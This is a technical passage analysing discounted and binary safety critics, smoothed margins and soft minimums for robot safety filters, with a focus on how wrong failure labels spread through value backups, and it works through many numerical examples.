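Discounting adds the term (1 − γ)ℓ(s), which pulls each state's value towards that state's margin. If two guesses for V differ by at most e at any state, they differ by at most γe after one backup, because the backup multiplies the next state's value by γ and a minimum or maximum can't enlarge the difference. A solution doesn't change under the backup, so if the largest difference between two solutions were d, then d would have to be no larger than γd. When γ < 1, this is only possible if d = 0, so there is only one solution.

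Akametalu and colleagues tested their discounted backup on a simulated point whose position and speed had to stay within limits. They started the backup from zero everywhere instead of from the margins, and the result was within 0.0003 of the usual one. The undiscounted backup did not converge from that start.

### How far upstream a failure reaches

Consider a path of safe states with margin m and no alternative actions, leading to a failure with margin −δ, where δ is the depth of the failure. (This δ is unrelated to the constant in the hinge loss.) Let V_k be the value k steps before the failure. At the failure itself V₀ = −δ, and each earlier state has

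V_k = (1 − γ)m + γV_{k−1}

Subtracting both sides from m shows that the gap m − V_k shrinks by the factor γ at each step. It starts at m + δ, so

V_k = m − (m + δ)γᵏ

This is negative as long as

k < ln(1 + δ/m) / (−ln γ)

The upstream reach is the largest whole number below this limit. The table lists the reach for m = 1 and the number of backups needed to reduce any starting error to 1% of its size.

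| γ | Reach, δ = 1 | The same at 15 steps a second | Reach, δ = 0.1 | Backups needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.9 seconds | 1 | about 90 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 4.5 seconds | 9 | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 46 seconds | 95 | about 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 7.7 minutes | 953 | about 46,000 |

Lowering the discount factor γ raises safety values or leaves them unchanged. The discounted backup is a weighted average of the margin ℓ(s) and min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}, which is never larger than ℓ(s), and a lower γ gives the margin more weight. If all labels are correct, the only misclassification discounting can cause is therefore marking an unsafe state as safe.

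In the braking car example, the margin is +1 on the road and −1 at a wall, with 15 steps a second. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 m and six seconds to stop, so if it brakes slightly too late, it hits the wall almost 90 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the value is negative only if the car would hit the wall within 68 steps under full braking, which at 30 m/s means within about 85 m of the wall. If the filter intervenes only at that point, the car still hits the wall at about 7 m/s, even under full braking.

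Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and γ is 0.95. Discounting shortens the stretch of road marked unsafe before the wall from 40 m to about 16 m. This reduces the error if the wall is a labelling mistake, but if the wall is real, the filter starts braking too late and the car hits it at more than 15 m/s.

γ has to be above (1 + δ/m)^(−1/T) to cover a failure that the system can postpone for T steps. This bound is about 0.9924 for the car at 30 m/s. It would be about 0.952 for the fourteen steps of warning in the block-lifting experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, if the margins were equal. T can come from physics, as with braking time, or from recordings in which someone marks the failure and the last moment when the system could have prevented it. Some systems have no useful T. LaValle's aeroplane in the cave could circle until it ran out of fuel, and the backups would take a very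 long time to converge with a γ high enough to cover that.

The reach is a fixed number of steps, so its duration in seconds also depends on the length of a step. Akametalu and colleagues write the discount factor as γ = exp(−λΔt), where Δt is the step length and λ is a rate per second. If a trainer goes from 15 steps a second to 30 and leaves γ at 0.99, the reach falls from 4.5 seconds to 2.3. Replacing γ with its square root, about 0.995, keeps the reach at 4.5 seconds.

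### Shallow failures and rescaled margins

In an undiscounted backup, only the signs of the margins affect which states are unsafe, but discounting makes their sizes matter too, through the ratio δ/m. A failure of depth 0.1 reaches back only 9 steps at γ = 0.99, although it may be just as unacceptable as one of depth 1.

Noisy labels can bring the margins of real failures close to zero, which shortens their reach. In the previous section, a margin function fitted to the average of Gemini's labels gave safe states about +0.90 and real failures about −0.13. At γ = 0.99, this cuts the reach of a real failure from 68 steps to 13. Correcting for the known error rates restores the margins to +1 and −1 and the reach to 68 steps. The same effect can usefully limit the reach of false failures if spurious failure labels are rare among similar images and the classifier scores those images only just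 below zero. A hinge loss does not guarantee such scores, because it barely constrains their size.

Combining different kinds of margin raises a similar problem. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for swerving on slippery roads in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. Their margin combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of whether the car is about to spin. They divide each part by its own scale factor and note that this preserves its sign. However, the scaling changes how far upstream a failure reaches under a discounted backup. Suppose the distance sets the safe margin at 1 and a spin has depth 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the spin reaches 40 steps upstream. Halving the scale factor for stability increases the depth to 1 and the reach to 68 steps, even though the definition of a spin hasn't changed.

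A designer can extend the reach of failure labels without raising γ by capping the safe margins. With all safe margins capped at 0.1 and failures left at −1, both correct and spurious failure labels reach back 238 steps at γ = 0.99.

### A positive threshold extends both reaches

With a threshold c between zero and m, the filter intervenes wherever V_k is below c, which is true for

k < ln( (m + δ)/(m − c) ) / (−ln γ)

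For m = δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a threshold of c = 0.2 increases the reach from 68 steps to 91, which would be just enough for the car at 30 m/s. For a failure of depth 0.1, it increases the reach from 9 steps to 31, so the threshold extends the reach proportionally more for shallow failures.

The reach of spurious labels of the same depth grows by exactly as many steps. The threshold also excludes every state whose own margin is below 0.2, even if no failure lies ahead. Raising γ to 0.9925 would extend the reach of the deep failure about as far without that side effect, but the backup would converge more slowly.

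### Raising γ during training

Some trainers start with a low γ and raise it because a low γ needs fewer backups, as the table's backups-needed column shows. At γ = 0.95, about 90 full backups remove nearly all the effect of the critic's arbitrary starting values, and the resulting critic can then be the starting point for training at a higher γ. AnySafe, for example, raises γ from 0.85 to 0.9999, which extends the reach for equal margins from 4 steps to 6,931.

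Akametalu and colleagues measured the benefit of such a head start in a related setting. They kept λ fixed, changed the system (for instance, by making the simulated point heavier), and started the new calculation from the old solution. This reduced computing time by 1% to 36%, depending on the system and the grid. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of different γ schedules on the same flawed labels.

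Raising γ can only lower the exact solution, so states can change from safe to unsafe but not back. A spurious failure label first makes the states just before it look unsafe, then states further upstream. A critic that passes its tests at γ = 0.95 may therefore classify a whole corridor as unsafe by the end of training. With raw labels, the tolerable rate of spurious labels, (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), also falls as γ rises.

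The order in which states change from safe to unsafe as γ rises gives a clue to the cause. If the margins are +1 and −1 and no path avoids the failure, a state that is safe at γ = 0.99 but unsafe at 0.999 is between 69 and 692 steps before a labelled failure. Saving a copy of the critic at each value of γ allows this comparison to be made later.

In an exact calculation on a finite table of states, the schedule could even end at γ = 1. The discounted values lie between the true V and the margins ℓ. Repeating the undiscounted backup lowers ℓ to V and leaves V unchanged, so it also reaches V from any starting values in between.

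This argument can fail when a neural network estimates some values too low. Suppose the network gives −0.1 to stopping in s2, where the correct value is +1. At γ = 1, every backup returns −0.1. At γ = 0.9999, each backup shrinks the error by 0.01%, and the value turns positive after 954 backups. Even a γ very close to 1 therefore corrects such errors, though slowly.

### A critic that only learns safe or unsafe

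Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, avoid discounting altogether. Their critic gives each pair of a state and an action the value 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe, so the signs are reversed compared with V. With i(s) = 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, the backup is

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × min over next actions of b(next state, next action)

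Without discounting, the backup is a logical OR, so an action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. A failure's value of 1 does not shrink as it propagates back to earlier states, however many steps away they are.

The equation still has more than one solution. Rating everything unsafe always satisfies it, since every state then leads to a state rated unsafe. Castellano and colleagues call this the spurious solution. For any other solution, let C be the set of states with at least one action rated safe. They prove that if C isn't empty, the system can stay in C forever without failing, and it does so under any policy that avoids the actions rated unsafe. They also prove that the system can't enter C from outside without passing through a failure.

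The proof follows from the OR. If an action taken from a state in C is rated safe, that state is not a failure and the next state must also have a safe action, so the next state is in C too. If a non-failure state outside C had an action leading into C, the equation would rate that action safe and the state would be in C, which is a contradiction.

For the row of five states with a stop in s2, this leaves two solutions. In one, s1 and s2 are safe, and in the other, no state is. The critic can't classify s2 as safe and s1 as unsafe, because s1 leads to s2. The graded equation, by contrast, allowed a range of values for s2.

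The theorem does not ensure that C contains every safe state. Suppose a one-way road forks into two lay-bys, and the car can stop in either but can't drive from one to the other. The critic may rate both lay-bys as safe, only the left, only the right, or neither. The first three ratings meet the theorem's conditions and keep the car safe, but the second and third exclude a safe lay-by.

Castellano and colleagues give the network examples that they know are safe, to keep it away from the spurious solution. In their test, these examples are a small grid of states and actions around a pendulum's upright balanced position. The training program adds recorded transitions that the backup currently rates as unsafe, and trains the network until it reproduces every label in both sets. It then recomputes the unsafe labels with the updated network and repeats until the labels and the network agree. Castellano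 and colleagues observed that the safe examples helped to prevent the network from collapsing into rating everything as unsafe, but the theorem does not establish this.

The task was to keep the pendulum from falling past the horizontal, using five levels of torque. The binary critic was compared with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues, which was trained with γ = 0.9999 on the angle left before the horizontal. Across five training runs, the pendulum fell far less often with the binary critic. After training, each critic was tested with a policy that chose at random among the actions the critic classified as safe. The binary critic's safety rate was perfect according to the paper's text, but "almost perfect" according to a figure caption. The discounted critic reached 100% only at its strictest thresholds, where it allowed much less variety in the actions.

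Discounting itself probably explains little of this difference. Even a fall of depth 0.05 after margins of 1 has a reach of 487 steps at γ = 0.9999, and the training episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Slow learning at such a high γ is a more likely cause. The discounted critic's training also included extra exploratory actions, and only the binary method used known-safe examples, so the falls during training depend on more than the choice of backup.

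### One wrong label in the binary critic

All failure labels in the pendulum test were correct, so the effects of wrong labels must be inferred from the equation and the training program. In the equation, a false failure label marks as unsafe every state from which the system can't avoid the mislabeled state, however far away it is. Discounting with γ = 0.99 would have stopped this spread after 68 steps.

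The training program also makes it hard for correct labels to offset a spurious one. Suppose the pendulum passes through the same safe state a hundred times and is wrongly labeled unsafe once. The program adds only unsafe transitions to its training data, so it includes the wrong label and leaves out the 99 correct ones. The network then has to fit the wrong label exactly, because training continues until it reproduces every label. The wrong label applies only to the action taken on that visit, so the state still counts as safe if the network keeps rating another action there as safe. A known-safe example nearby can also limit the error by moving the network's estimate toward safe.

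The same rule also helps when labels miss failures. If a labeller misses a failure on 99 visits to a state and marks it on one, the one correct label puts the state in the unsafe set, and the 99 misses don't remove it. But if the labeller always misses the failure and no labelled failure follows, the critic can include the state in C. The theorem then guarantees safety only against labelled failures.

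A wrong entry in the known-safe set is worse, because the program never recomputes those labels. Suppose someone includes a pendulum position from which a fall is unavoidable. Any action that leads there from a state without a failure label counts as safe, and so do the actions before it. No discount limits how far the error spreads, so one wrong entry can make a long path to a fall count as safe.

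The theorem can help detect a wrong known-safe example. No solution of the equation can rate a state as safe if a labelled failure is unavoidable from it, so a wrong example contradicts the equation. If the pendulum returns to the position in that example and takes the same action, the training data will contain both labels for it, and the network can never reproduce both. If training never finishes, that is therefore a reason to check the known-safe examples. But with continuous states the pendulum will rarely return to exactly the same position, and a flexible network can fit both labels by rating a tiny region around the wrong example as safe, so training may finish despite the error.

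The lay-by example suggests that each region the system can't reach from the others needs its own known-safe example. Otherwise, the network's initial guess may determine whether that region counts as safe.

### Discounting without changing the sign

Other researchers have looked for a discounted backup that has a single solution and still identifies the right unsafe region. The formulation by Akametalu and colleagues does this only approximately. They choose a ceiling L that no margin exceeds, subtract it from every margin so that none is positive, discount the result, take the minimum over time and add L back:

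Z = L + min over time of γᵗ(ℓ − L)

For a path with margins at the ceiling, Z equals V_k in the formula above, so a failure again reaches 68 steps when L = δ = 1 and γ = 0.99. If the safe margins are lower, a failure reaches further under the common backup than under Z, because the common backup's reach depends on m and Z's depends on L.

Akametalu and colleagues show that two thresholds on Z enclose the boundary between safe and unsafe states, though no single threshold marks it. The lower threshold is zero, and every state with Z at or below it is unsafe. The upper threshold is L(1 − γⁿ), and every unsafe state has Z at or below it if the smallest margin on the path always occurs within n steps. For L = 1, γ = 0.99 and n = 100, the upper threshold is 0.63. A filter that uses it misses no failure within 100 steps, but it also rejects every state whose own margin is below 0.63. With this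 filter, a spurious label of depth 1 would affect states up to 168 steps away.

In their box example, Akametalu and colleagues used discount rates of λ = 0.1 and 0.2 and allowed two seconds for the worst margin, which puts the upper threshold at 18% and 33% of L, respectively. As expected, the boundaries were tighter with the smaller rate. Both thresholds assume the labels are correct, so a state that they prove unsafe may count as unsafe only because of a spurious label.

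*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* keeps the sign exact by multiplying the margins themselves by γᵗ, without shifting them first. In discrete steps, the backup for avoiding failure becomes

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ × max over actions of V(next state) }

Multiplying by a positive discount factor doesn't change a value's sign, so V is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. The backup also has only one solution. At k steps before a failure of depth δ, the value is −δγᵏ, which is negative for any k. Wrong labels therefore also spread as far as they would without discounting, so a spurious failure label makes V negative at the same states.

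In exchange, the safe states lose their margin. If the system runs forever, γᵗℓ shrinks towards zero on every safe path, so its minimum over time is zero. The table compares the two backups at γ = 0.99 for margins of +1 and −1.

| Steps before the failure | Common discounted backup | Sign-preserving backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | −0.90 |
| 68 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| 200 | +0.73 | −0.13 |
| 458 | +0.98 | −0.01 |
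| no failure ahead | +1 | 0 |

The threshold has to be zero or slightly below, because even the safest state here has value zero and a positive threshold would reject every state. A network with typical errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish a state 458 steps before a failure from one that never leads to failure, so the reach is still limited in practice, though it is longer than 68 steps. Errors around zero can also make safe states anywhere look unsafe. Calculating only over a fixed number of steps keeps the safe values positive but ignores any failure beyond those steps.

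The paper tests the method on a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around a disc of radius 0.5 m. With a reported γ of about 0.95, the trained network's boundary lay close to that of an undiscounted calculation. (The discount rate and step length in the paper would give 0.90.) Given its speed and turning rate, a car that can no longer avoid the disc hits it in less than a second, or within about nine steps, so the test doesn't show whether a network can get the sign right hundreds of steps ahead. The paper also leaves open whether training with a neural network always converges to the right solution.

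The common backup can also preserve the sign if all safe margins are zero, because setting m = 0 in the formula for V_k gives −δγᵏ, the same value as the sign-preserving backup. Ganai and colleagues define such a margin in their survey as a cost that is zero where the system violates no constraint and positive where it does. With this cost, failure labels, including wrong ones, have their full reach without any change to the backup, but small values are as hard to tell from zero as they are with the sign-preserving backup.

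Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, have a different aim. They want one policy that does its task and stays safe, without a separate filter. Leaving out random disturbances, their joint value for a state and an action is

Q = (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ } + γ min{ r + best next Q, Q_safe }

Here r is the task reward and Q_safe is the safety value of the policy being trained. The second minimum caps the joint value at Q_safe, however much reward is expected. Rao and colleagues report near-zero safety violations on simulated control tasks.

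Rao and colleagues use the common discounted backup for their safety value, so discounting still limits how far back both right and wrong labels spread. At γ = 0.99 and with equal margins, the value's sign changes 68 steps before a failure. They describe the safe set as valid only as γ approaches 1.

However, a wrong label can influence the joint policy from further away, because the cap depends on the size of the safety value and not just its sign. One hundred steps before a spurious failure, the safety value is +0.27 instead of +1. This would not trigger an ordinary filter with a threshold of zero. In the joint backup, the lower value keeps Q below 0.3 even if the task reward on that route is much higher, so the policy may choose a less rewarding route to avoid a failure that doesn't exist. Q_safe is also computed from the policy's own next actions instead of the safest ones. A spurious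 label on the policy's current route therefore lowers the safety value even where the system could still leave that route, until training moves the policy to another one.

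## Smoothing the margin function and the minimum

Discounting limits how far upstream a failure label reaches but leaves the label in place, whereas smoothing can sometimes remove a lone wrong label. The effect on wrong labels differs greatly depending on whether the trainer smooths the margin function ℓ or the minimum. Smoothing ℓ prevents neighbouring states from having very different margins. Smoothing the minimum makes every state along a path contribute to the safety value, not only the one with the lowest margin.

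### Islands too thin to survive

A margin function is Lipschitz continuous if it changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance, and *CrossSafe* includes this property in its definition of the margin function. If one state has margin m, a state at distance d from it then has a margin of at least m − Ld. A state within m/L of the first therefore can't have a negative margin, whatever its label.

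In the braking car example, a labeller marked the clear road from 50 m to 51 m as a failure. If the fitted margin m is 0.5 at both ends of this patch and L is 0.5 per metre, then m/L is 1 m. The middle of the patch is half a metre from either end, so its margin is at least 0.25. The margin therefore stays positive across the patch, and the 40 m of road before it is no longer falsely classed as unsafe at 20 m/s. With these numbers, the margin can turn negative only in a patch longer than 2 m.

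The limit on steepness removes any thin failure region, whether or not its label is correct, so it also removes a real pothole one metre long. The fitted margin is positive at the pothole, and the critic therefore rates driving into it as safe at any speed.

Smoothness does help with failures that fall between samples. *Latent Barrier Steering* (2026) checks planned paths at a series of waypoints and uses the fact that every point on a straight segment is within half the segment's length of one end. If consecutive waypoints are at most h apart and each has a margin of at least Lh/2, no point between them has a negative margin. For the car at 20 m/s and 15 frames a second, h is about 1.3 m, so a margin of 0.33 at each frame is enough. But this guarantee applies only to the fitted margin, so a path across a pothole that the fit had erased would also be certified as safe.

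A latent safety filter measures distance between latent states, not in metres. Spilling one Skittle on a tablecloth of the same colour may change the latent state very little, in which case the spill is thin in latent space no matter how long the Skittle stays there.

### Which label gives way

The rule assumes that the neighbouring states keep their margin m. But a fit can satisfy the limit on steepness by lowering the neighbours' margins, and smoothing then makes the spurious patch larger.

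The hinge-type loss penalises safe images with margins below δ. If a single image among safe ones is labelled a failure and gets margin c, an image at distance d from it can have a margin of at most c + Ld. Raising c slightly lets the margin of every safe image still below δ rise too. The best fit therefore gives the failure-labelled image a negative margin only if its weight in the loss exceeds the combined weight of the safe images within δ/L of it.

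With 9,800 safe labels and 200 failure labels, averaging the loss over each group separately gives each failure label 49 times the weight of a safe one. If a spurious failure label has 100 safe images nearby, they outweigh it, and the margin at the mislabeled image ends up positive. If only 20 are nearby, the spurious label outweighs them, so the margin there ends up negative and may turn negative at some of the 20 as well.

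Whether a real failure survives smoothing depends on the same count. Five failure labels at the same spot would outweigh 240 safe images, so recording a thin failure several times protects it from being smoothed away. Fixed spurious labels also accumulate at one spot, though independent ones rarely do.

### Rescaling changes the reach, not the set

Dividing all margins by ten makes both L and m ten times smaller, so m/L stays the same and no island disappears. A small L alone is therefore little evidence that a margin function resists wrong labels well.

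More generally, suppose we rescale the margin using an increasing function g with g(0) = 0, such as tanh, which maps all numbers to between −1 and +1. Because g keeps numbers in the same order, the smallest margin on a path is still the smallest, and the best path is still the best. The undiscounted safety value changes from V to g(V), which has the same sign. The safe set therefore stays the same, including any errors caused by wrong labels.

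Under discounting, tanh does make a difference, because it alters the ratio between the depth of the failure and the safe margin. These are the reaches at γ = 0.99:

| Safe margin | Depth of failure | Reach before tanh | Reach after tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.5 | 3 | 193 steps | 114 steps |

Adding tanh to keep the margins bounded can therefore more than double the reach of a shallow spurious label, even though every image is still classified the same way.

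Some filters turn margins into probabilities. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats the margin as the logit of a classifier, so the probability of failure is 1/(1 + e^ℓ). One of the paper's filters predicts a short stretch of the robot's path and intervenes if the highest failure probability along it exceeds a threshold. The state with the highest failure probability is the one with the lowest margin, so the filter is still using the minimum margin. For example, a probability threshold of 20% is equivalent to a margin threshold of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. One spurious label on the path therefore triggers the filter as easily as it would without the conversion to probabilities.

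### A gradient penalty for the margin function

When ℓ is a classifier, as in the latent filters that *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes, its output tends to jump at the edge of the failure set, which makes L large and m/L tiny. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove that jump for a different reason. Their filter, LatentCBF, needs the safety value to decline gradually on the way to a failure. It samples many actions and picks the one closest to the controller's proposal that doesn't lower the value too fast, for example by more than a tenth in one step, instead of taking over only when the value falls below a threshold. With a classifier margin, nearly all actions look equally safe until the last moment.

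They prove that a smooth margin gives a smooth value. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the steepness limits of the margin and of the discounted value. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the system takes the same action in both. If γL_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

The proof compares the values of two states a distance d apart. When the minimum comes from the current margins, the values differ by at most L_ℓ d. When it comes from the next states, they differ by at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ d + γL_f L_V d. So L_V is at most L_ℓ or at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V. Solving the second inequality for L_V gives the fraction in the theorem.

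If a step never moves two states farther apart, L_f is at most 1 and the value is no steeper than the margin. At γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, the value may be about twice as steep as the margin. At L_f = 1.02, γL_f exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no bound.

The condition is strict for systems with momentum or a heading. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues simulated a car that moves at 1 m/s in 0.1-second steps. Two cars in the same place with different headings drift apart, so L_f is about 1.05 if distance weights metres and radians equally. The theorem then requires γ below about 0.951, but they list 0.995 for training critics. Giving the heading more weight in the distance would satisfy the condition, but the bound would then allow larger changes in value when the car turns. They acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in a latent space and that contacts can weaken the bound. They use the theorem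 mainly as a reason to smooth ℓ.

Even where the theorem holds, it limits only how sharply the value can change from one state to the next. It does not limit how many states a surviving spurious patch makes unsafe.

#### How the penalty works

The method needs only the usual safe and failure labels. One term in the loss raises the average margin of safe images and lowers that of failure images. Another penalises the margin function if its slope differs from a chosen target at random points on straight lines between safe and failure images in the latent space. A third, the hinge-type loss with δ = 0, puts the zero of the margin function at the edge of the failure set.

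The penalty encourages a slope without enforcing it, so nobody can determine L from the settings and rely on the thin-island rule. There is also a tradeoff between satisfying the penalty and fitting the labels. On the real arm, the researchers gave the hinge term ten times the weight of the slope penalty, while in simulation they did the reverse. A heavier hinge term makes the fit follow individual labels more closely, including wrong ones. In their sensitivity tests, a heavier slope penalty also shrank the margins, which cancels part of the gain in m/L.

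#### What the tests measured

In simulation, the researchers compared margin functions trained with and without the penalty on 100 runs of an unfiltered controller.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one-step change in margin, average over runs | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| States falsely unsafe | 2.5% | 0.60% |
| States falsely safe | 0.63% | 1.0% |

The F1 score rose although the margin function missed more failures, because the score treats "safe" as the positive class. Failures made up about 14% of the states, so the share of failures missed rose from about 5% to about 7%. Smoothing is unlikely to have caused this shift, because it would do so by erasing thin failures, and the two obstacles were discs a metre across, which the car needs ten steps to cross. The difference may only reflect where each network happened to place its zero.

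If the margin can change by at most 0.17 per step, it takes at least three steps to fall from 0.5 to below zero. A failure with margins of 0.5 just before and after it would therefore have to last at least five steps to register. If the margin can change by up to 1.2 per step, a failure lasting one step can register.

For the hardware test, the researchers used the bag of Skittles again and ran each filter 60 times, from three starting positions. LatentCBF lifted the bag without a spill in 80% of runs. A filter that switches to a safe policy at a threshold succeeded in 38%, even though it used the same smooth value function, and so did LatentCBF without the gradient penalty. The improvement therefore needed both the smooth margin and the new way of choosing actions. No filtered run spilled, and every unsuccessful one ended with the bag still on the table. The unfiltered controller also succeeded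 in 38% of runs but spilled in the other 62%.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues did not corrupt any labels in these tests, and the labels for the simulated car came from the simulator. The results show that a margin function can become much smoother and still classify well when its labels are good. The tests did not measure whether smoothing removes wrong labels.

### A soft minimum makes safe paths look worse

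The exact minimum depends on one state at a time, so a training algorithm that follows gradients learns nothing from the others. A common replacement is the log-sum-exp soft minimum. For margins a₁ to a_N it is

−(1/β) ln( e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_N) )

The number β sets the sharpness of the soft minimum, which approaches the true minimum as β grows. Much of the analysis comes from work on signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time such as "always stay out of the zone". *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives the standard bounds: the soft minimum of N values is never above the true minimum and never more than ln(N)/β below it. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adds that the soft minimum is strictly below the true minimum whenever there are two or more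 values.

Engineers often want this bias because a positive soft minimum guarantees that the true minimum is also positive, so a path that passes the check meets the requirement. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) and *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) both use the soft minimum for this guarantee.

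For a safety critic, the bias accumulates along the path. If all N states have the same margin m, the soft minimum is m − ln(N)/β, so it falls below the true minimum by ln(N)/β, the largest error the bounds allow. With β = 10 and m = 0.2, the soft minimum is +0.005 over seven states and −0.008 over eight. A safe path is therefore classified as unsafe after eight states, about half a second at 15 frames a second, even if every label is correct.

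Using the soft minimum in the backup has the same effect, since nesting it step by step gives the same result as applying it to the whole path. Stopping then no longer counts as safe. In the row of five states, the value of waiting in s2 would have to equal the soft minimum of the state's margin and that same value, but this soft minimum is always lower than the value. The equation therefore has no finite solution, and repeated backups lower the value without limit.

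Discounting stops the fall. On an endless path of equal margins, the value settles at a distance x below the margin, where

x = (γ/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

For β = 10, x is about 0.34 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.72 at γ = 0.9999. Safe states with margins smaller than x look unsafe. If γ is raised during training, more of these states get negative values, much as if spurious labels were spreading. Raising β to 100 cuts x to a tenth.

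This smoothing does not weaken a spurious label. With one state at −1, 99 at +1 and β = 10, the soft minimum is −1.00 to two decimals, because the term for the −1 is almost five hundred million times as large as each of the others. A lower β also does not make up for a steep margin function. *Latent Barrier Steering* derives a limit on how steep its soft minimum over waypoints can be, and that limit depends on the steepness of the safety score and of the planner but not on β.

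### Averaging hides real failures too

Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by N removes the bias against long paths:

−(1/β) ln( (e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_N)) / N )

*STLCCP* (2023) calls this form "mellowmin", after a similar operator in reinforcement learning, and shows that it exceeds the true minimum by at most ln(N)/β. If all states on a path have the same margin, the smoothed minimum now equals that margin, however long the path is. But a positive result no longer guarantees that every state on the path is safe.

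*STLCG++* (2025) describes another version, an average that weights each margin a by e^(−βa), so low margins count most. The table compares all the versions on a path of 100 states.

| Form | β | All 100 at +1 | One at −1, 99 at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | – | +1 | −1 |
| Soft minimum | 1 | −3.61 | −3.67 |
| Soft minimum | 10 | +0.54 | −1.00 |
| Averaged form | 1 | +1 | +0.94 |
| Averaged form | 10 | +1 | −0.54 |
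| Weighted average | 1 | +1 | +0.86 |
| Weighted average | 10 | +1 | −1.00 |

At β = 1, the single −1 barely affects the averaged form. This helps if the −1 is a labelling mistake but is dangerous if it is a collision, and the formula gives +0.94 in both cases. With margins of +1 and −1, the result depends on the share of failure states on the path and turns negative when that share exceeds 1/(1 + e^β), which is 27% at β = 1. The gripper that squeezes a tomato for half a second produces about eight failure frames, and a 100-frame path containing them still scores +0.59. Extra safe frames after the squeeze raise the score further, so good behaviour after a failure offsets it, which the minimum was meant to prevent.

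A trainer could choose β so that isolated failure frames don't count but longer failures do. At β = 3, the cutoff is just under 5% of the path. This works if spurious labels are isolated and real failures last for many frames. But fifteen spurious frames in a row from one misplaced boundary would count as a failure, and a collision visible in only one frame would not.

Each backup in the averaged form combines only the current margin and the next value, so each step halves the weight of everything further ahead. With no discounting and margins of +1 for safe states and −1 for failures, a failure makes the value negative for one step before it at β = 1 and for 14 steps at β = 10. The averaged form therefore limits how far back failures spread even when γ is unchanged, and it does so equally for real and spurious failures.

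*STLCG++* notes that people who train neural networks commonly raise β during training to approach the exact minimum. Any tolerance of wrong labels is then temporary. With the lone −1, the smoothed minimum is +0.94 at β = 1 but −0.54 at β = 10, so a path that looked safe early in training later looks unsafe, although no label has changed.

### Critics that estimate the chance of failure

Another way to soften the minimum is to estimate how likely a failure is. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced SQRL, the method that served as a comparison in the block-lifting experiment. Its critic learns

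Q(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) × γ × average of Q(next state, next action)

As in the binary critic, i(s) is 1 for labelled failures and high values mean danger. The average is over possible next states and the actions the policy may take. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing. The filter rejects actions whose value reaches a threshold. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same kind of critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over.

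Suppose a safe state is always labeled a failure. Its value is then 1, and the value k steps earlier, on a path certain to lead there, is γᵏ. With the default settings of Srinivasan and colleagues, γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the label blocks actions up to six steps before the state. With the settings Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for seven tasks, this limit is between two and eight steps, depending on the task. The same limit applies to real failures, so these critics suit systems that can recover within a few steps.

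The short reach comes from the low discount factor, not from using probabilities. At γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, the label would reach back 229 steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a related problem when they plotted their critic for navigation tasks. When they set γ too high, large risk estimates spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

If the path leads to the mislabelled state only with probability q, the value k steps earlier is qγᵏ. If the policy rarely reaches that state, the spurious label may therefore never push the value of earlier states over the threshold. But the label can make a road count as unsafe even when the other lane is free, whereas a minimum-based critic needs only one safe way round to count the road as safe.

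In the fork example, the left lane has a spurious label, the right lane is free, and the policy picks each half the time. At the fork, turning left has a value of 0.7 and turning right a value of 0. One step earlier, driving on has a value of 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.25, which is above the threshold, and the value stays above it up to three steps before the fork. If the critic's values were calculated on the assumption that the filter would block the left turn, the values before the fork would all be zero. Srinivasan and colleagues define their critic that way but computed its training targets with actions from the unfiltered policy. Early in training, the critic's estimates were so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions.

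A fixed spurious label can also keep the agent from collecting data in some states. In SQRL's training procedure, an episode ends when the agent reaches a state labelled as failure. If the only route to a region passes through a mislabelled state, the agent never visits that region, and the critic's values there are guesses.

Independent errors add up in these critics too. If each visit to a safe state has probability p of being labeled a failure, the value on an endless safe path is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At γ = 0.7, this value is 0.03 for p = 1%, but 0.14 for Gemini's spurious rate of 4.8%, which is enough to block every action at a threshold of 0.1. The value reaches that threshold at p ≈ 3.2%, and this limit falls as γ rises.

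*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that an agent explores a new task cautiously. Spurious failure labels also raise this estimate, adding to the deliberate bias.

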